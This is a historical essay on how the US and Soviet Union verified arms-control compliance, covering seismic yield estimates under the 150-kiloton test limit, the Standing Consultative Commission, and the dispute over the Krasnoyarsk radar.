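By spring 1985 Soviet delegates had told the Americans that 18 SS-25 launchers were in service, and in June 1986 the American defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, counted 72. Reagan called the violation irreversible because the Soviet Union could not unlearn what it had learned from the tests. In 1986 he cited Soviet noncompliance when he announced that the United States would exceed SALT II's numerical limits.

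### Open broadcasts under START

The 1991 START treaty instead required each side to broadcast its telemetry openly during a flight test and then give the other a recording. The two sides no longer had to decide whether a particular channel was necessary for verification. The United States also no longer had to worry about revealing which signals it intercepted, since it was entitled to all of them.

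The two governments also agreed on how to calculate the disputed quantity. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* sets out procedures for determining the throw-weight a missile demonstrated in a flight test. The U.S. Department of Defense's list of later agreements under START includes procedures for weighing missiles, which would have helped in the argument over the SS-13. Under these rules, both sides gave up a good deal of secrecy about their newest weapons, which neither had been willing to do in 1979.

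### A limit of 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. American officials settled on that number to satisfy the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, not because it was easy to measure. The director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Kissinger then learned overnight that Schlesinger would accept nothing lower than 150, and he raised the figure before the Soviets could answer.

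This account comes from *The Politics of Verification* (1993), an article in the journal *Science & Global Security* by Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine, both critics of the Reagan and Bush administrations. Van der Vink worked for a consortium of seismologists, and Paine for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site.

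Seismic stations throughout the world record a 150-kiloton explosion, so it is easy to detect and identify, but it is hard to distinguish from a 200-kiloton one. The two governments recognized that bomb designers could not predict yields exactly either, and agreed to what officials called the "whoops" clause, which tolerated one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

### From a tremor to a yield

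Seismologists estimate a yield in two steps. They first calculate the explosion's magnitude from the earliest waves to arrive, which travel through the body of the earth:

magnitude = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the largest movement of the ground in the first few seconds, in nanometers, *T* is the length of one wave cycle in seconds, and *C* corrects for the distance between the explosion and the station. They average the results from many stations and then convert the magnitude into a yield:

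magnitude = *a* + *b* log₁₀(yield) + *c*

The constants *a* and *b* come from past explosions of known yield. The Americans mainly used tests in Nevada, along with some French tests in the Sahara, and the US government kept its values of *a* and *b* secret. The last term, *c*, corrects for differences in geology and is zero for Nevada.

This correction is large because the rock beneath Nevada is unusually hot. Heat in the upper mantle, the layer below the crust, weakens seismic waves as they pass through it. The rock under the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is cooler and transmits the waves with less loss. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal from Kazakhstan than from Nevada. An analyst who leaves out *c* will overestimate every Soviet test by the same factor:

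estimated yield = true yield × 10^(*c*/*b*)

American scientists had seen this effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island where the waves also lose little strength. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. The ratio of the two yields, 3.75, is the value of 10^(*c*/*b*) for that site, so we can work an example without knowing the secret constants. If the Nevada formula overstated the yield of a Soviet test by the same factor, a lawful explosion of 150 kilotons would appear to be 150 × 3.75, or about 560 kilotons.

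The difference in magnitude behind this error is small. If *b* were 0.8, for instance, *c* would be about 0.46 of a magnitude unit. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a modest error about geology can cause a large error in a bomb's estimated yield.

### Half a correction

The two countries began observing the limit in 1976, and the Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American seismic network, soon reported Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government strongly rejected the claims.

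In 1977 the center's scientific review panel agreed unanimously that its estimates needed a correction for geology. But the panel chose a correction about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. The table illustrates the effect of such a choice, again using the Longshot ratio. Its figures are not the actual American estimates, because the correction for Kazakhstan may have differed from the one for Alaska.

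| Correction applied | Estimate for a lawful 150-kiloton test | Largest test that would appear lawful |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 560 kilotons | 40 kilotons |
| Half of *c* | About 290 kilotons | About 77 kilotons |
| All of *c* | 150 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The panel called its choice "conservative". The choice reduced the risk of missing a violation but increased the risk of a false alarm, and officials who saw only the resulting yields could not easily have known this.

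The best remedy was for the Soviet Union to disclose the true yields of a few explosions that foreign stations had already recorded. Seismologists could then calibrate a curve for Kazakhstan instead of using Nevada's. The 1974 treaty provided for an exchange of yields and other data for two tests in each geologically distinct area, but only after ratification. Because the United States declined to ratify the treaty, it went without the data it needed to check compliance until June 1988. The Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. An inspector who tried to infer a chip's workload from its power use would likewise have to calibrate the readings against known workloads.

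### What "a factor of two" meant

Even a perfect correction leaves random error. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two. For a test at exactly the 150-kiloton limit, this means that 95 percent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and slightly more than half between 118 and 190. A country testing at the limit would thus appear to break the treaty about half the time, and one test in 40 would appear to be 300 kilotons or more.

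The Nixon and Ford administrations considered this good enough. They reasoned that repeated tests above the limit would show up in the average, and that a single violation would bring little military advantage. The Reagan administration interpreted the same uncertainty differently, and its witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might have been as large as 300.

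Van der Vink and Paine object that this confuses the range of possible error with the range in which a country could safely cheat. An explosion of 300 kilotons has less than one chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below, and is equally likely to register as more than 600. A Soviet official planning such a test could not choose which error the Americans would make. If the errors were independent, the chance that three such tests in a row would all look lawful is less than one in 64,000. The objection is sound for random error but would not apply to a systematic mistake, such as too large a correction for geology, so it also depends on calibration.

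Combining different kinds of measurement could also reduce the random error. Explosions produce several kinds of waves, including surface waves and waves trapped in the earth's crust, and each gives a separate estimate of the yield. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*n*. For methods with a factor of two, combining two reduces the uncertainty to 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have made the extra measurements easier. Officials nevertheless kept quoting a factor of two to policymakers.

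From 1981 until 1990, the executive branch repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the limit. Reagan's secret directive of February 1985 used the phrase while acknowledging "ambiguities in the pattern of Soviet testing" and uncertainties in verification. When Congress asked in June 1988 for the basis of this conclusion, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency answered that a violation was likely because the United States could not yet verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. This was poor reasoning, since uncertainty about a measurement is not evidence that the true value is over the limit.

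### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration wanted to replace seismic estimates with a method called CORRTEX, which measures an explosion at close range. Workers drill a second hole about ten meters from the shaft that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. For a few thousandths of a second, instruments on the surface record how quickly the cable shortens. Analysts then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

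Based on four trials in Nevada, the administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3 for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar types of rock. Like seismic methods, CORRTEX infers the yield from the way the ground moves, although officials called it a "direct" measurement. At a depth of 700 meters, an error of one meter in the distance between the bomb and the cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on which data analysts use. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, measurements over 4.5 milliseconds gave an average yield of 110 kilotons, and a narrower selection gave 60. Analysts knew which data to use because of earlier tests in similar rock, which was also a form of calibration.

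Van der Vink and Paine also point out in *The Politics of Verification* that CORRTEX cannot detect a secret test, because it works only where the testing country has announced an explosion and allowed a foreign crew to prepare for it. Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post in Reagan's Defense Department, wrote in 1988 that officials who opposed a complete test ban regarded such limitations "as virtues". Work on CORRTEX took time away from the methods a complete ban would need.

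At their Moscow summit, the two governments agreed to try the method together. Each would explode a device at its own test site while scientists from the other country measured the blast. The first explosion took place in Nevada in August 1988, with several dozen Soviet scientists present, and the second at Semipalatinsk on September 14. In a statement that day (Reagan Library, 1988), the White House said the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that the Soviet Union should now accept its routine use.

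The Nevada results were embarrassing for the United States. *The Washington Post* reported that the American cables, one in the bomb's shaft and the other in the neighboring hole, gave readings of about 155 and 163 kilotons, both over the 150-kiloton limit. The State Department said the test was "in conformity" with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said its yield was clearly below 150 kilotons. The Soviet news agency, TASS, reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140 kilotons, and pointed out that American instruments had registered an American "violation".

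All these statements could be correct. The higher CORRTEX reading was 16 percent above the Soviet seismic figure, well within the accuracy the Americans claimed for the method. But the American government interpreted the measurement error in favor of its own test, which it had not done for Soviet tests.

Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, calculated a yield of 113 kilotons for the explosion at Semipalatinsk from its surface waves and body waves, using seismologists' existing calibration curves. The experiment has since attracted interest outside nuclear policy, and Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, propose an exchange of experts on AI verification.

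### How far the accusations were false alarms

The accusation of a pattern of Soviet violations was very probably a false alarm. After the best available correction for geology, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than the expected scatter. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for Congress, found that all the Soviet estimates lay within the 90 percent range for tests at or below the limit. It also concluded that CORRTEX would not greatly improve on well-calibrated seismic measurements. Van der Vink directed the study, so it does not independently support his later article, but it drew on a large panel that included weapons-laboratory scientists and a former CIA director. When administration witnesses called the study flawed, the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked for technical evidence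 and received none.

Further evidence appeared in 1989, when a Soviet journal published the yields of many past explosions. A seismic station in Norway had recorded four of the more recent ones, and its measurements matched the published yields to within 30 percent. Four explosions is a small sample, and a consistent match would not by itself reveal whether every published yield had been understated by the same proportion. The joint experiment offered a check, because Americans had measured that explosion on site. The American government refused to release the result or the yields the Soviet Union had provided for five earlier tests, although, according to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet Union had agreed to publication.

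The government also softened the charge without withdrawing it. In its February 1990 report to Congress, the Bush administration no longer described violations as "likely" but said that "past evidence suggested" that some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit. The Senate consented to ratification that September, after the two governments negotiated new verification procedures.

This evidence does not prove that every Soviet test was lawful. Seismic measurements could not distinguish a 160-kiloton test from a 150-kiloton one, and the two governments had agreed in advance to overlook an occasional excess of about that size. But the evidence does not support the claims of much larger violations that Reagan's officials made to Congress.

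## How doubts were raised in the Standing Consultative Commission

In the 1970s the United States usually raised its doubts about Soviet compliance privately with the Soviet government. For the SALT agreements it used the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in Geneva at least twice a year from 1973. Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and advisers. They spent most of their time on practical matters, such as how to dismantle an old missile silo, and little on compliance questions.

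The main public account is the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a record of a secret hearing, which the government released with many deletions. The witnesses included Sidney Graybeal, the first regular American commissioner, and his successor, Robert Buchheim. The committee also printed a State Department report from July 1979 that described each case. Graybeal and Buchheim were judging their own work, and the State Department wanted the Senate to approve SALT II, so these accounts probably give the most favorable view of the Commission.

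### From a photograph to a question

A compliance question began with American intelligence analysts, who compared what they saw with the text of the agreements. If something looked inconsistent, a working group from several departments reviewed the evidence and prepared options. The president decided whether to raise the matter. The commissioner then put it to the Soviet side, at a session or in writing between sessions. An intelligence officer on the delegation advised on how to do this without revealing the source.

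Buchheim told the senators that officials chose their questions largely case by case. He would leave out any question that endangered an intelligence source, was trivial, or would take more intelligence work than it was worth. A question also had to relate to a term of an agreement, so American delegates could not simply ask what the Soviet Union was doing at a particular site.

This review could stop a false alarm before it reached the Commission in Geneva. In 1975 analysts studied signs that the Soviet Union might have "blinded" American satellites with something like a laser. They concluded that the cause was several large fires along broken natural gas pipelines. The United States did not raise the matter, but the press later reported the incident as a Soviet violation.

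The review also took time. The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19, the large missile that replaced many SS-11s, in April 1973, and the United States did not ask about it until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, a CIA official, said analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume. Graybeal added that officials had disagreed about how to approach the subject. He thought it was right to establish the facts first, but warned that delay could encourage the Soviets to test American resolve.

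### Silos, a radar, a net and some shelters

In 1973 American analysts found the Soviet Union building extra silos of a different design at several missile fields. The Interim Agreement banned new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1972, so the silos would have clearly violated it if they were meant for missiles. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a skeptical review of the SALT I cases, counted about 150 of these silos and noted that they had launcher-type suspension and blow-away doors.

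Soviet delegates answered that the silos were hardened launch control posts. The Americans kept asking about the silos and watching them through 1975 and 1976. They closed the matter early in 1977 because their own intelligence showed that the silos were control posts. The Heritage Foundation agreed that the Soviet Union was unlikely to risk installing 150 illegal missiles in plain view. But it asked what had happened to the old control posts, because if they still worked, the new silos could in theory have had another use.

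The radar case was less clear. To keep either side from turning its anti-aircraft network into a missile defense, the ABM Treaty prohibited testing air-defense equipment "in an ABM mode", which roughly means against long-range missiles. In 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar for the SA-5, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, was tracking ballistic missiles. The Soviets might have been starting to upgrade the SA-5, or they might have been using the radar to measure the missiles' test flights. The American delegation had declared in April 1972 that it would not object to radars used for such measurements.

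The Soviet delegates denied testing any air-defense radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit radars used for range safety or measurement. Graybeal admitted that the American declaration "may have hurt us". Soon afterward the tracking stopped. The Americans never established publicly what it had been for. They said that an upgrade would have required much more testing and visible changes to the rest of the SA-5 system, and that they had seen no such changes.

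The United States raised concealment more than once. During 1974 the Soviet Union hid much more of its work on strategic weapons than before. The United States could still verify compliance with the agreements, but said it might not be able to if the trend continued. By early 1975 the concealment had stopped growing, and the United States did not insist that it end. In early 1977 analysts saw a large net over a silo that Soviet crews were converting at a test range. The United States objected that a net could hide changes to the silo's dimensions, which the Interim Agreement limited. Soviet officials replied that the agreement did not cover this activity, but later removed the net.

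The Soviet Union had a similar complaint about American silos. From 1973 the U.S. Air Force put prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet over Minuteman missile silos while crews modernized the silos. Earlier shelters had covered 700 square feet at most. Four to twelve silos were covered at any one time, each for ten days to four weeks. Soviet delegates called this deliberate concealment. The Americans replied that the shelters kept out the weather.

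In 1977 the Americans reduced the shelters' size by almost half. The Soviet delegates said the shelters still interfered with verification, and in November 1978 they added that the shelters made it harder to tell silos for single-warhead Minuteman missiles from those for the MIRVed version. American negotiators had made a similar complaint about the fields at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. The United States stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and both sides agreed in SALT II not to use such shelters over silos. Graybeal considered this the only legitimate compliance question the Soviet Union had raised.

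### What an answer was worth

The United States said the shelters were there because of the weather. This was very probably true, but the Soviet Union had little reason to accept it, because a government hiding something under a shelter would have said the same.

The value of an answer depends on how much likelier it is from a state that is complying than from one that is cheating:

new odds of compliance = old odds × (chance of this answer if complying ÷ chance of this answer if cheating)

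Suppose, using invented numbers, that an analyst in 1973 thought there was an 80 percent chance (odds of 4 to 1) that the new Soviet silos were lawful. If a complying government would certainly say they were for launch control, and a cheating one would say so nine times out of ten, that answer raises the chance only to about 82 percent. If the analyst then finds evidence inside the missile field that is nine times as likely if the silos are control posts as if they are launchers, the odds become 40 to 1, or about 98 percent. The answer alone is nearly worthless as evidence, but it gives analysts a specific claim to check, as they did with the silos over the next three years.

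An admission is better evidence of candor than a denial, because a cheating government has less reason to admit anything. Under the Interim Agreement, the Soviet Union could go above 740 submarine launchers only by scrapping an equal number of older ones. In 1975 American analysts expected Soviet delegates to report being six launchers over 740. The delegates reported 23, which required the Soviet Union to scrap more of its older launchers, and the Americans confirmed the figure. Soviet officials probably knew that American satellites could count submarines, so the report is only modest evidence of candor.

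In 1976 the Soviets admitted, before the Americans could raise it, that they had not finished dismantling 41 of the 51 old launchers due to be dismantled by early that year. They promised to finish by June 1 and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until then. Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the dismantling procedures, and the only violation he knew of. McCrory said there was no evidence that the Soviet Union had ever had more usable launchers than it was allowed.

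The State Department reported that the Soviet Union had met the June deadline, but the newspaper columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the work had dragged on until October and called the Soviet assurance a lie. The published testimony does not settle the dispute, partly because passages were deleted from it. In another case, after the two sides agreed on dismantling procedures in July 1974, Soviet delegates reported that their side had properly dismantled some surplus launchers at a test range for missile defenses. American intelligence found that the Soviets had not fully followed the procedures on several of them. The launchers were already out of action, so the Soviet Union gained nothing militarily, but the episode showed that the United States had to check Soviet notifications before accepting them.

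### Why the Commission lost standing

The Commission's rules kept its proceedings private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. Buchheim thought this made Soviet officials more forthcoming. He said they would put up with the word "cheating" in a closed room but not "out in the street". Graybeal said privacy let the two sides clear up an ambiguous event before outsiders decided the agreements were "coming unglued".

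Privacy also left public accusations unanswered. Melvin Laird, a former defense secretary, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the Soviet Union had "repeatedly, flagrantly, and indeed contemptuously" violated its treaties. Graybeal told the senators that Laird had stretched the facts, but the hearing was secret. Senator Edmund Muskie observed that the public would sooner believe a specific charge that nobody answered than a general assurance that officials had resolved everything. Six congressional committees received any understandings the Commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings where American officials decided which questions to raise. Buchheim did not think the committees learned which questions officials had dropped.

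Senator John Glenn feared that an administration that had worked hard to win support for SALT II would be slow to report a violation of it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that a doubt left unresolved would destroy the agreement. Both incentives were real, and the senators could not tell which was stronger without seeing the questions that officials had decided not to ask. The Heritage Foundation argued more broadly that debating legal details could obscure what Soviet behavior revealed about Soviet intentions, even when that behavior was technically legal.

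The Soviet delegates also tried to raise as many complaints as the Americans did. According to Buchheim, the two sides' complaints took up about equal time. One Soviet question concerned 177 launchers for Atlas and Titan I missiles that the United States had taken out of service by the end of 1966. Private buyers had since bought some of the silos, and one was used to store pesticides. Graybeal thought the Soviets had raised the launchers partly to match the number of American complaints. Buchheim was more sympathetic to the question, noting that some launchers were largely intact and that the Americans had never destroyed them as thoroughly as they now expected the Soviet Union to destroy its own.

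President Reagan made the accusations official on January 23, 1984, when he sent Congress a report it had requested on Soviet noncompliance. The fact sheet reproduced by the Reagan Library (1984) lists seven findings.

| Subject | Finding | Did the administration call its evidence ambiguous? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and toxin weapons | Repeated violations | No |
| Notice of a large military exercise in 1981 | Violation of a political commitment | No |
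| A large radar near Krasnoyarsk | "Almost certainly" a violation | No |
| Encrypted telemetry | Violation | No |
| SS-25 missile | "Probable" violation as a second new type | Yes |
| SS-16 missile, which SALT II banned | "Probable" violation | Yes |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | "Likely" violation | Yes |

The grading was more careful than the headlines such a list tends to produce. But the United States now had a public position on each subject, and the Soviet Union could not change course without appearing to admit guilt. Congress received four such reports in the three years to 1986, according to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Directive 260*. When newspapers published details of the December 1985 report, the Soviet news agency Tass called it an "anti-Soviet song and dance", as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Call Arms Pact Charges New U.S.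 ‘Song, Dance’*.

The Reagan administration maintained that it had first raised its main concerns privately, in the Commission and through other diplomatic channels, and that the Soviet Union had not stopped the activities. The scholar Jerry Everard disputes this in *Arms Control Discourse*. He argues that Reagan's officials played down the Commission from 1981 to 1985 and failed to use it in particular cases, and that press allegations of Soviet cheating made useful talks there even harder. Many of Reagan's appointees had belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which had campaigned against SALT II.

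Public accusations were also useful. In October 1985 Weinberger showed other NATO defense ministers photographs and charts of the alleged violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Uses Photos, Charts to Tell NATO That Soviets Violate Arms Pacts* reported that several found the evidence convincing, although most concluded that the allies needed more arms control with clear verification. In his 1991 *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, President Bush said that the American demand for strict compliance had produced positive results. Mikhail Gorbachev had been changing Soviet policy for several years by then, so the effect of the accusations is hard to isolate.

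Defenders of the Commission had made a similar claim about raising questions quietly. Buchheim wrote in 1979 that in every case either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or new information had settled American concerns. This is broadly true of the silos, the radar and the net, although a radar crew might also stop tracking missiles because it had all the data it needed. It is not true of the SS-19, which the Soviet Union kept deploying. SALT II accepted that missile's size as the upper limit for a "light" missile.

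The Commission succeeded mostly when the Soviet Union could change a practice with little sacrifice, such as by removing a net. Private questions gave the Soviet government little reason to make a large sacrifice, such as giving up a new missile or a large radar already under construction.

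## The Krasnoyarsk radar

In 1983, American analysts found a large radar on satellite photographs of the forest north of Krasnoyarsk, a city in central Siberia. Private questions failed to stop the project, and the two governments argued about it for the next six years. Soviet officials said it would track spacecraft. The Americans said it violated the ABM Treaty and might be part of a plan to defend the whole Soviet Union against missiles. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989, and papers from both governments have since revealed much of what officials believed in private.

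### Why the treaty limited radars

The ABM Treaty prohibited a nationwide defense against long-range missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each side to one defended area with up to 100 interceptors, the rockets that destroy incoming warheads. A government could hide extra interceptors indoors, just as it could hide spare missiles. The large radars that track warheads for the interceptors are much harder to hide, and they take years to build. For example, the Soviet Union began building a large early-warning radar at Pechora, in northern Russia, in September 1975, and the radar entered service only in 1984, according to Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002).

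Both governments also wanted large radars for early warning of an attack, which the treaty allowed. Article VI(b), in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, let each side build new ones only "along the periphery of its national territory and oriented outward". An outward-facing radar on the border can detect approaching missiles but is poorly placed to track them down to targets in the interior. If one side began building a large radar inland, the other would have years to respond before a nationwide defense could work. In talks published by the Office of the Historian, George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, described the rule to his Soviet counterpart as a sort of insurance policy.

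A separate agreed statement covered powerful phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. The text in FAS's *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) defines a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. Neither side could deploy a phased-array radar with a potential above three million unless it qualified for an exception. The transmitting antenna on Pechora-type radars measured 30 by 40 meters, or 1,200 square meters. At that size, an average power of 2,500 watts, about that of an electric kettle, would reach the limit.

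One of the exceptions allowed radars "for the purposes of tracking objects in outer space" to be built anywhere. This weakened a rule that was otherwise easy to check. Satellite photographs could show where a radar was and which way it faced, but not what its operators meant to track.

### The discovery

An American satellite first detected the radar in July 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that work had been under way for several years by then. American analysts concluded that Soviet officials must have planned it at least five years earlier. They were nearly right, since Podvig dates the Soviet government's approval to September 1979, three months after Brezhnev and Carter signed SALT II.

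The newspaper blamed the late discovery on cloud and the long Arctic night, but these can explain only part of the delay. The site is at about 58 degrees north, well south of the Arctic Circle, and has long days in summer. Cloud and darkness would probably not have spoiled every photograph taken over several years. Analysts may not have searched that stretch of forest closely.

Almost four years passed between the Soviet decision and the discovery, which reduced the warning that the rule was meant to provide. But in September 1987 American visitors judged that the radar was still at least two years from completion, so it could not have worked before late 1989. The United States thus had about six years' notice out of a possible ten.

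### The space-tracking claim

The United States raised the issue of the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn. The Soviet Union replied that the radar was for space tracking, which the treaty exempted. Podvig thinks the Soviet government had hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar this way.

The radar's position and direction counted against this claim. It stood about 740 kilometers from the nearest border and faced northeast, across thousands of kilometers of Soviet territory. Its antennas were tilted to detect objects rising over the horizon, like those of a warning radar. It also covered the northeastern approach, which had been the main gap in the Soviet warning network. There was no obvious reason to point a spacecraft-tracking radar in that direction from that site.

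The radar's design was further evidence, because it was the same type as the radar at Pechora, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged was for early warning. A senator argued in a speech preserved in the CIA's *Introduction of Bills and Joint Resolutions* that the Soviets had therefore already admitted the violation. That conclusion was somewhat hasty, since identical radars can do different jobs, but Soviet officials still had a lot to explain.

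Their claim was partly true. According to Podvig, the radar would certainly have tracked objects in space, and Soviet engineers had developed their first warning radars from models designed to track satellites. But the whole warning network was also supposed to track spacecraft. If a secondary use had qualified a radar for the exception, either side could have put a warning radar anywhere it liked.

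By 1987 people without access to secret photographs could check some of this themselves. That April, *Jane's Defence Weekly* published a picture of the site from a Swedish company that sold satellite images. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that the picture appeared to confirm the American charge. In February the Senate had voted 93 to 2 for a resolution that, in a passage Reagan quoted, called the radar a clear violation.

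### What officials wrote in private

American officials agreed that the radar was illegal but disagreed about its purpose. Richard Perle, an assistant defense secretary, said that such radars were the foundation of any nationwide missile defense. The CIA was more cautious. Its officer for strategic programs, Lawrence Gershwin, told Congress in June 1985 that the radar could pass tracking data to other radars, which would then guide interceptors, but that this did not necessarily mean the Soviet Union intended to build a nationwide system. Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that Robert Gates, then the head of CIA analysis, wrote that the radar was "potentially quite vulnerable" and that analysts disagreed about how well it would suit missile defense.

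On June 19, 1986, the CIA completed a secret report on the radar. *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) summarizes the report. The CIA judged that the radar would close a gap in Soviet early warning. Soviet planners chose the illegal site because it was near transport and saved money. A legal radar would have had to be on the remote northeastern coast, and covering the same area might have required two. The US government released no part of the report until 2000.

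Six months later, Vitaly Katayev, a Soviet official in the defense department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, reached much the same conclusion. On December 24, 1986, he wrote a reference note about a speech in which Gates had accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty. Katayev (1986) wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts" Article VI(b) because its antenna faced into the country to cover the northeastern direction of attack. He also noted that Soviet officials had given the Americans numerous explanations about monitoring space, which the Americans disputed.

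Katayev's note is unusually good evidence because he was writing for his superiors and had nothing to gain from conceding the point. It also agrees closely with the CIA's report, which he could not have seen. So by the end of 1986, specialists on both sides thought the radar was for early warning and was in the wrong place. The public dispute continued for almost three more years, but better intelligence would have made little difference by then, because the two governments were arguing about what the Soviet Union should have to do about the radar and what it might get in return.

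### Three congressmen visit

In September 1987 the Soviet government allowed three Democratic congressmen, four congressional staff members and two American scientists to visit the site. One of the staff members, Christopher Paine, later co-wrote the critique of American estimates of Soviet nuclear tests. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, arranged the visit, though the Central Committee had refused his request to show Americans a different secret site in February.

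The group spent four hours there and saw several floors of the receiver building and two of the transmitter building. They took about 1,000 photographs and brought home concrete samples. They reported that the construction was shoddy and that nothing had been hardened to survive a nuclear explosion, which made the radar an unlikely choice for directing a missile defense. Their Soviet hosts repeated that the radar was for tracking satellites.

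The congressmen also said that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). This conclusion was weak. The thin walls were relevant to whether the radar could help fight a nuclear war, but Article VI(b) concerned its location and direction, and the visit changed nothing about those. The radar's unfinished state could not matter much either, because if a violation began only when someone switched the radar on, the rule would provide no early notice.

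The State Department replied that only dismantling the radar would resolve the matter. Shultz later said that the visit had confirmed what the Americans already knew. This was unfair to the visitors, whose findings supported the CIA's doubts about missile defense. The visit was also a remarkable change in Soviet behavior. But inspectors are most useful when the facts are in doubt, and most of the important facts about this radar were already known by 1987.

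### Bargaining over demolition

The Soviet position changed in stages.

| Date | Soviet position | What the Soviet Union wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1983 | The radar is for tracking spacecraft and is legal | Nothing |
| October 1985 | Stop construction | The United States gives up new radars in Greenland and Britain |
| October 1987 | Stop construction for a year | Nothing |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the radar | The United States observes the ABM Treaty for nine or ten more years |
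| September 1988 | Turn it into an international center for space research | American agreement to keep part of the site |
| September 1989 | Dismantle the radar completely | Nothing |

A memo of November 21, 1987, shows that Soviet leaders had discussed some of these offers in advance. Its signatories included the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, the defense minister and the head of the KGB. According to the National Security Archive's translation, *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, they suggested extending the pause in construction if the Americans stopped work on their radar in Britain. As a last resort, they would dismantle the equipment if both countries promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reported that a Soviet official made nearly the same offer in public eight months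 later.

The Soviet leaders wanted the ten-year promise because Reagan hoped to build a nationwide missile defense, the Strategic Defense Initiative. They were trying to use the radar, which violated the treaty, as leverage to keep the United States bound by it. The Americans refused to make concessions to get a violation corrected.

After a review of the ABM Treaty in August 1988, the American delegation called the radar a "significant violation of a central element" of the agreement. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that the United States could not conclude new agreements on long-range or defensive weapons while the radar existed. It also threatened to declare a "material breach", which would have given the United States legal grounds to suspend or leave the treaty. A National Security Council paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations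 of the United States, 1981–1988* quotes the legal test, which was whether a violation affected a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Reagan never made the declaration. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he wrote in his diary two days before leaving office that there was no time for it.

Gorbachev proposed the space center in a speech in Krasnoyarsk in September 1988. Shevardnadze met Shultz in Washington later that month and asked why anyone would destroy a building that scientists could use. Shultz asked whether the radar would still be there. According to a second record from the Office of the Historian, the Soviet negotiators offered to destroy the face of the transmitting antenna but wanted to keep the building behind it. William Burns, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, said that both the transmitter and the receiver had to go.

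*Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Shultz from the American advisers Nitze and Timbie, explained this demand by proposing two tests. The site must lose its ability to give early warning, and rebuilding a radar there must take as long as the negotiators of 1972 had expected. Removing the electronics would meet only the first test. With the two large buildings still standing, Soviet engineers could have installed new equipment and had a working radar much sooner. Both antennas and both buildings therefore had to go, but the power supply and the offices could stay. These tests were a sensible way to decide how much to demolish because they followed from the reason for the rule.

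In October the Soviet government handed the site to its Academy of Sciences without admitting a violation. A West European ambassador told the Los Angeles Times that the dispute had become largely a matter of saving face (*Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

### The admission

Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and wrote to President Bush that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar without conditions. On October 23 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", had been an open violation of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reported his claim that the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out.

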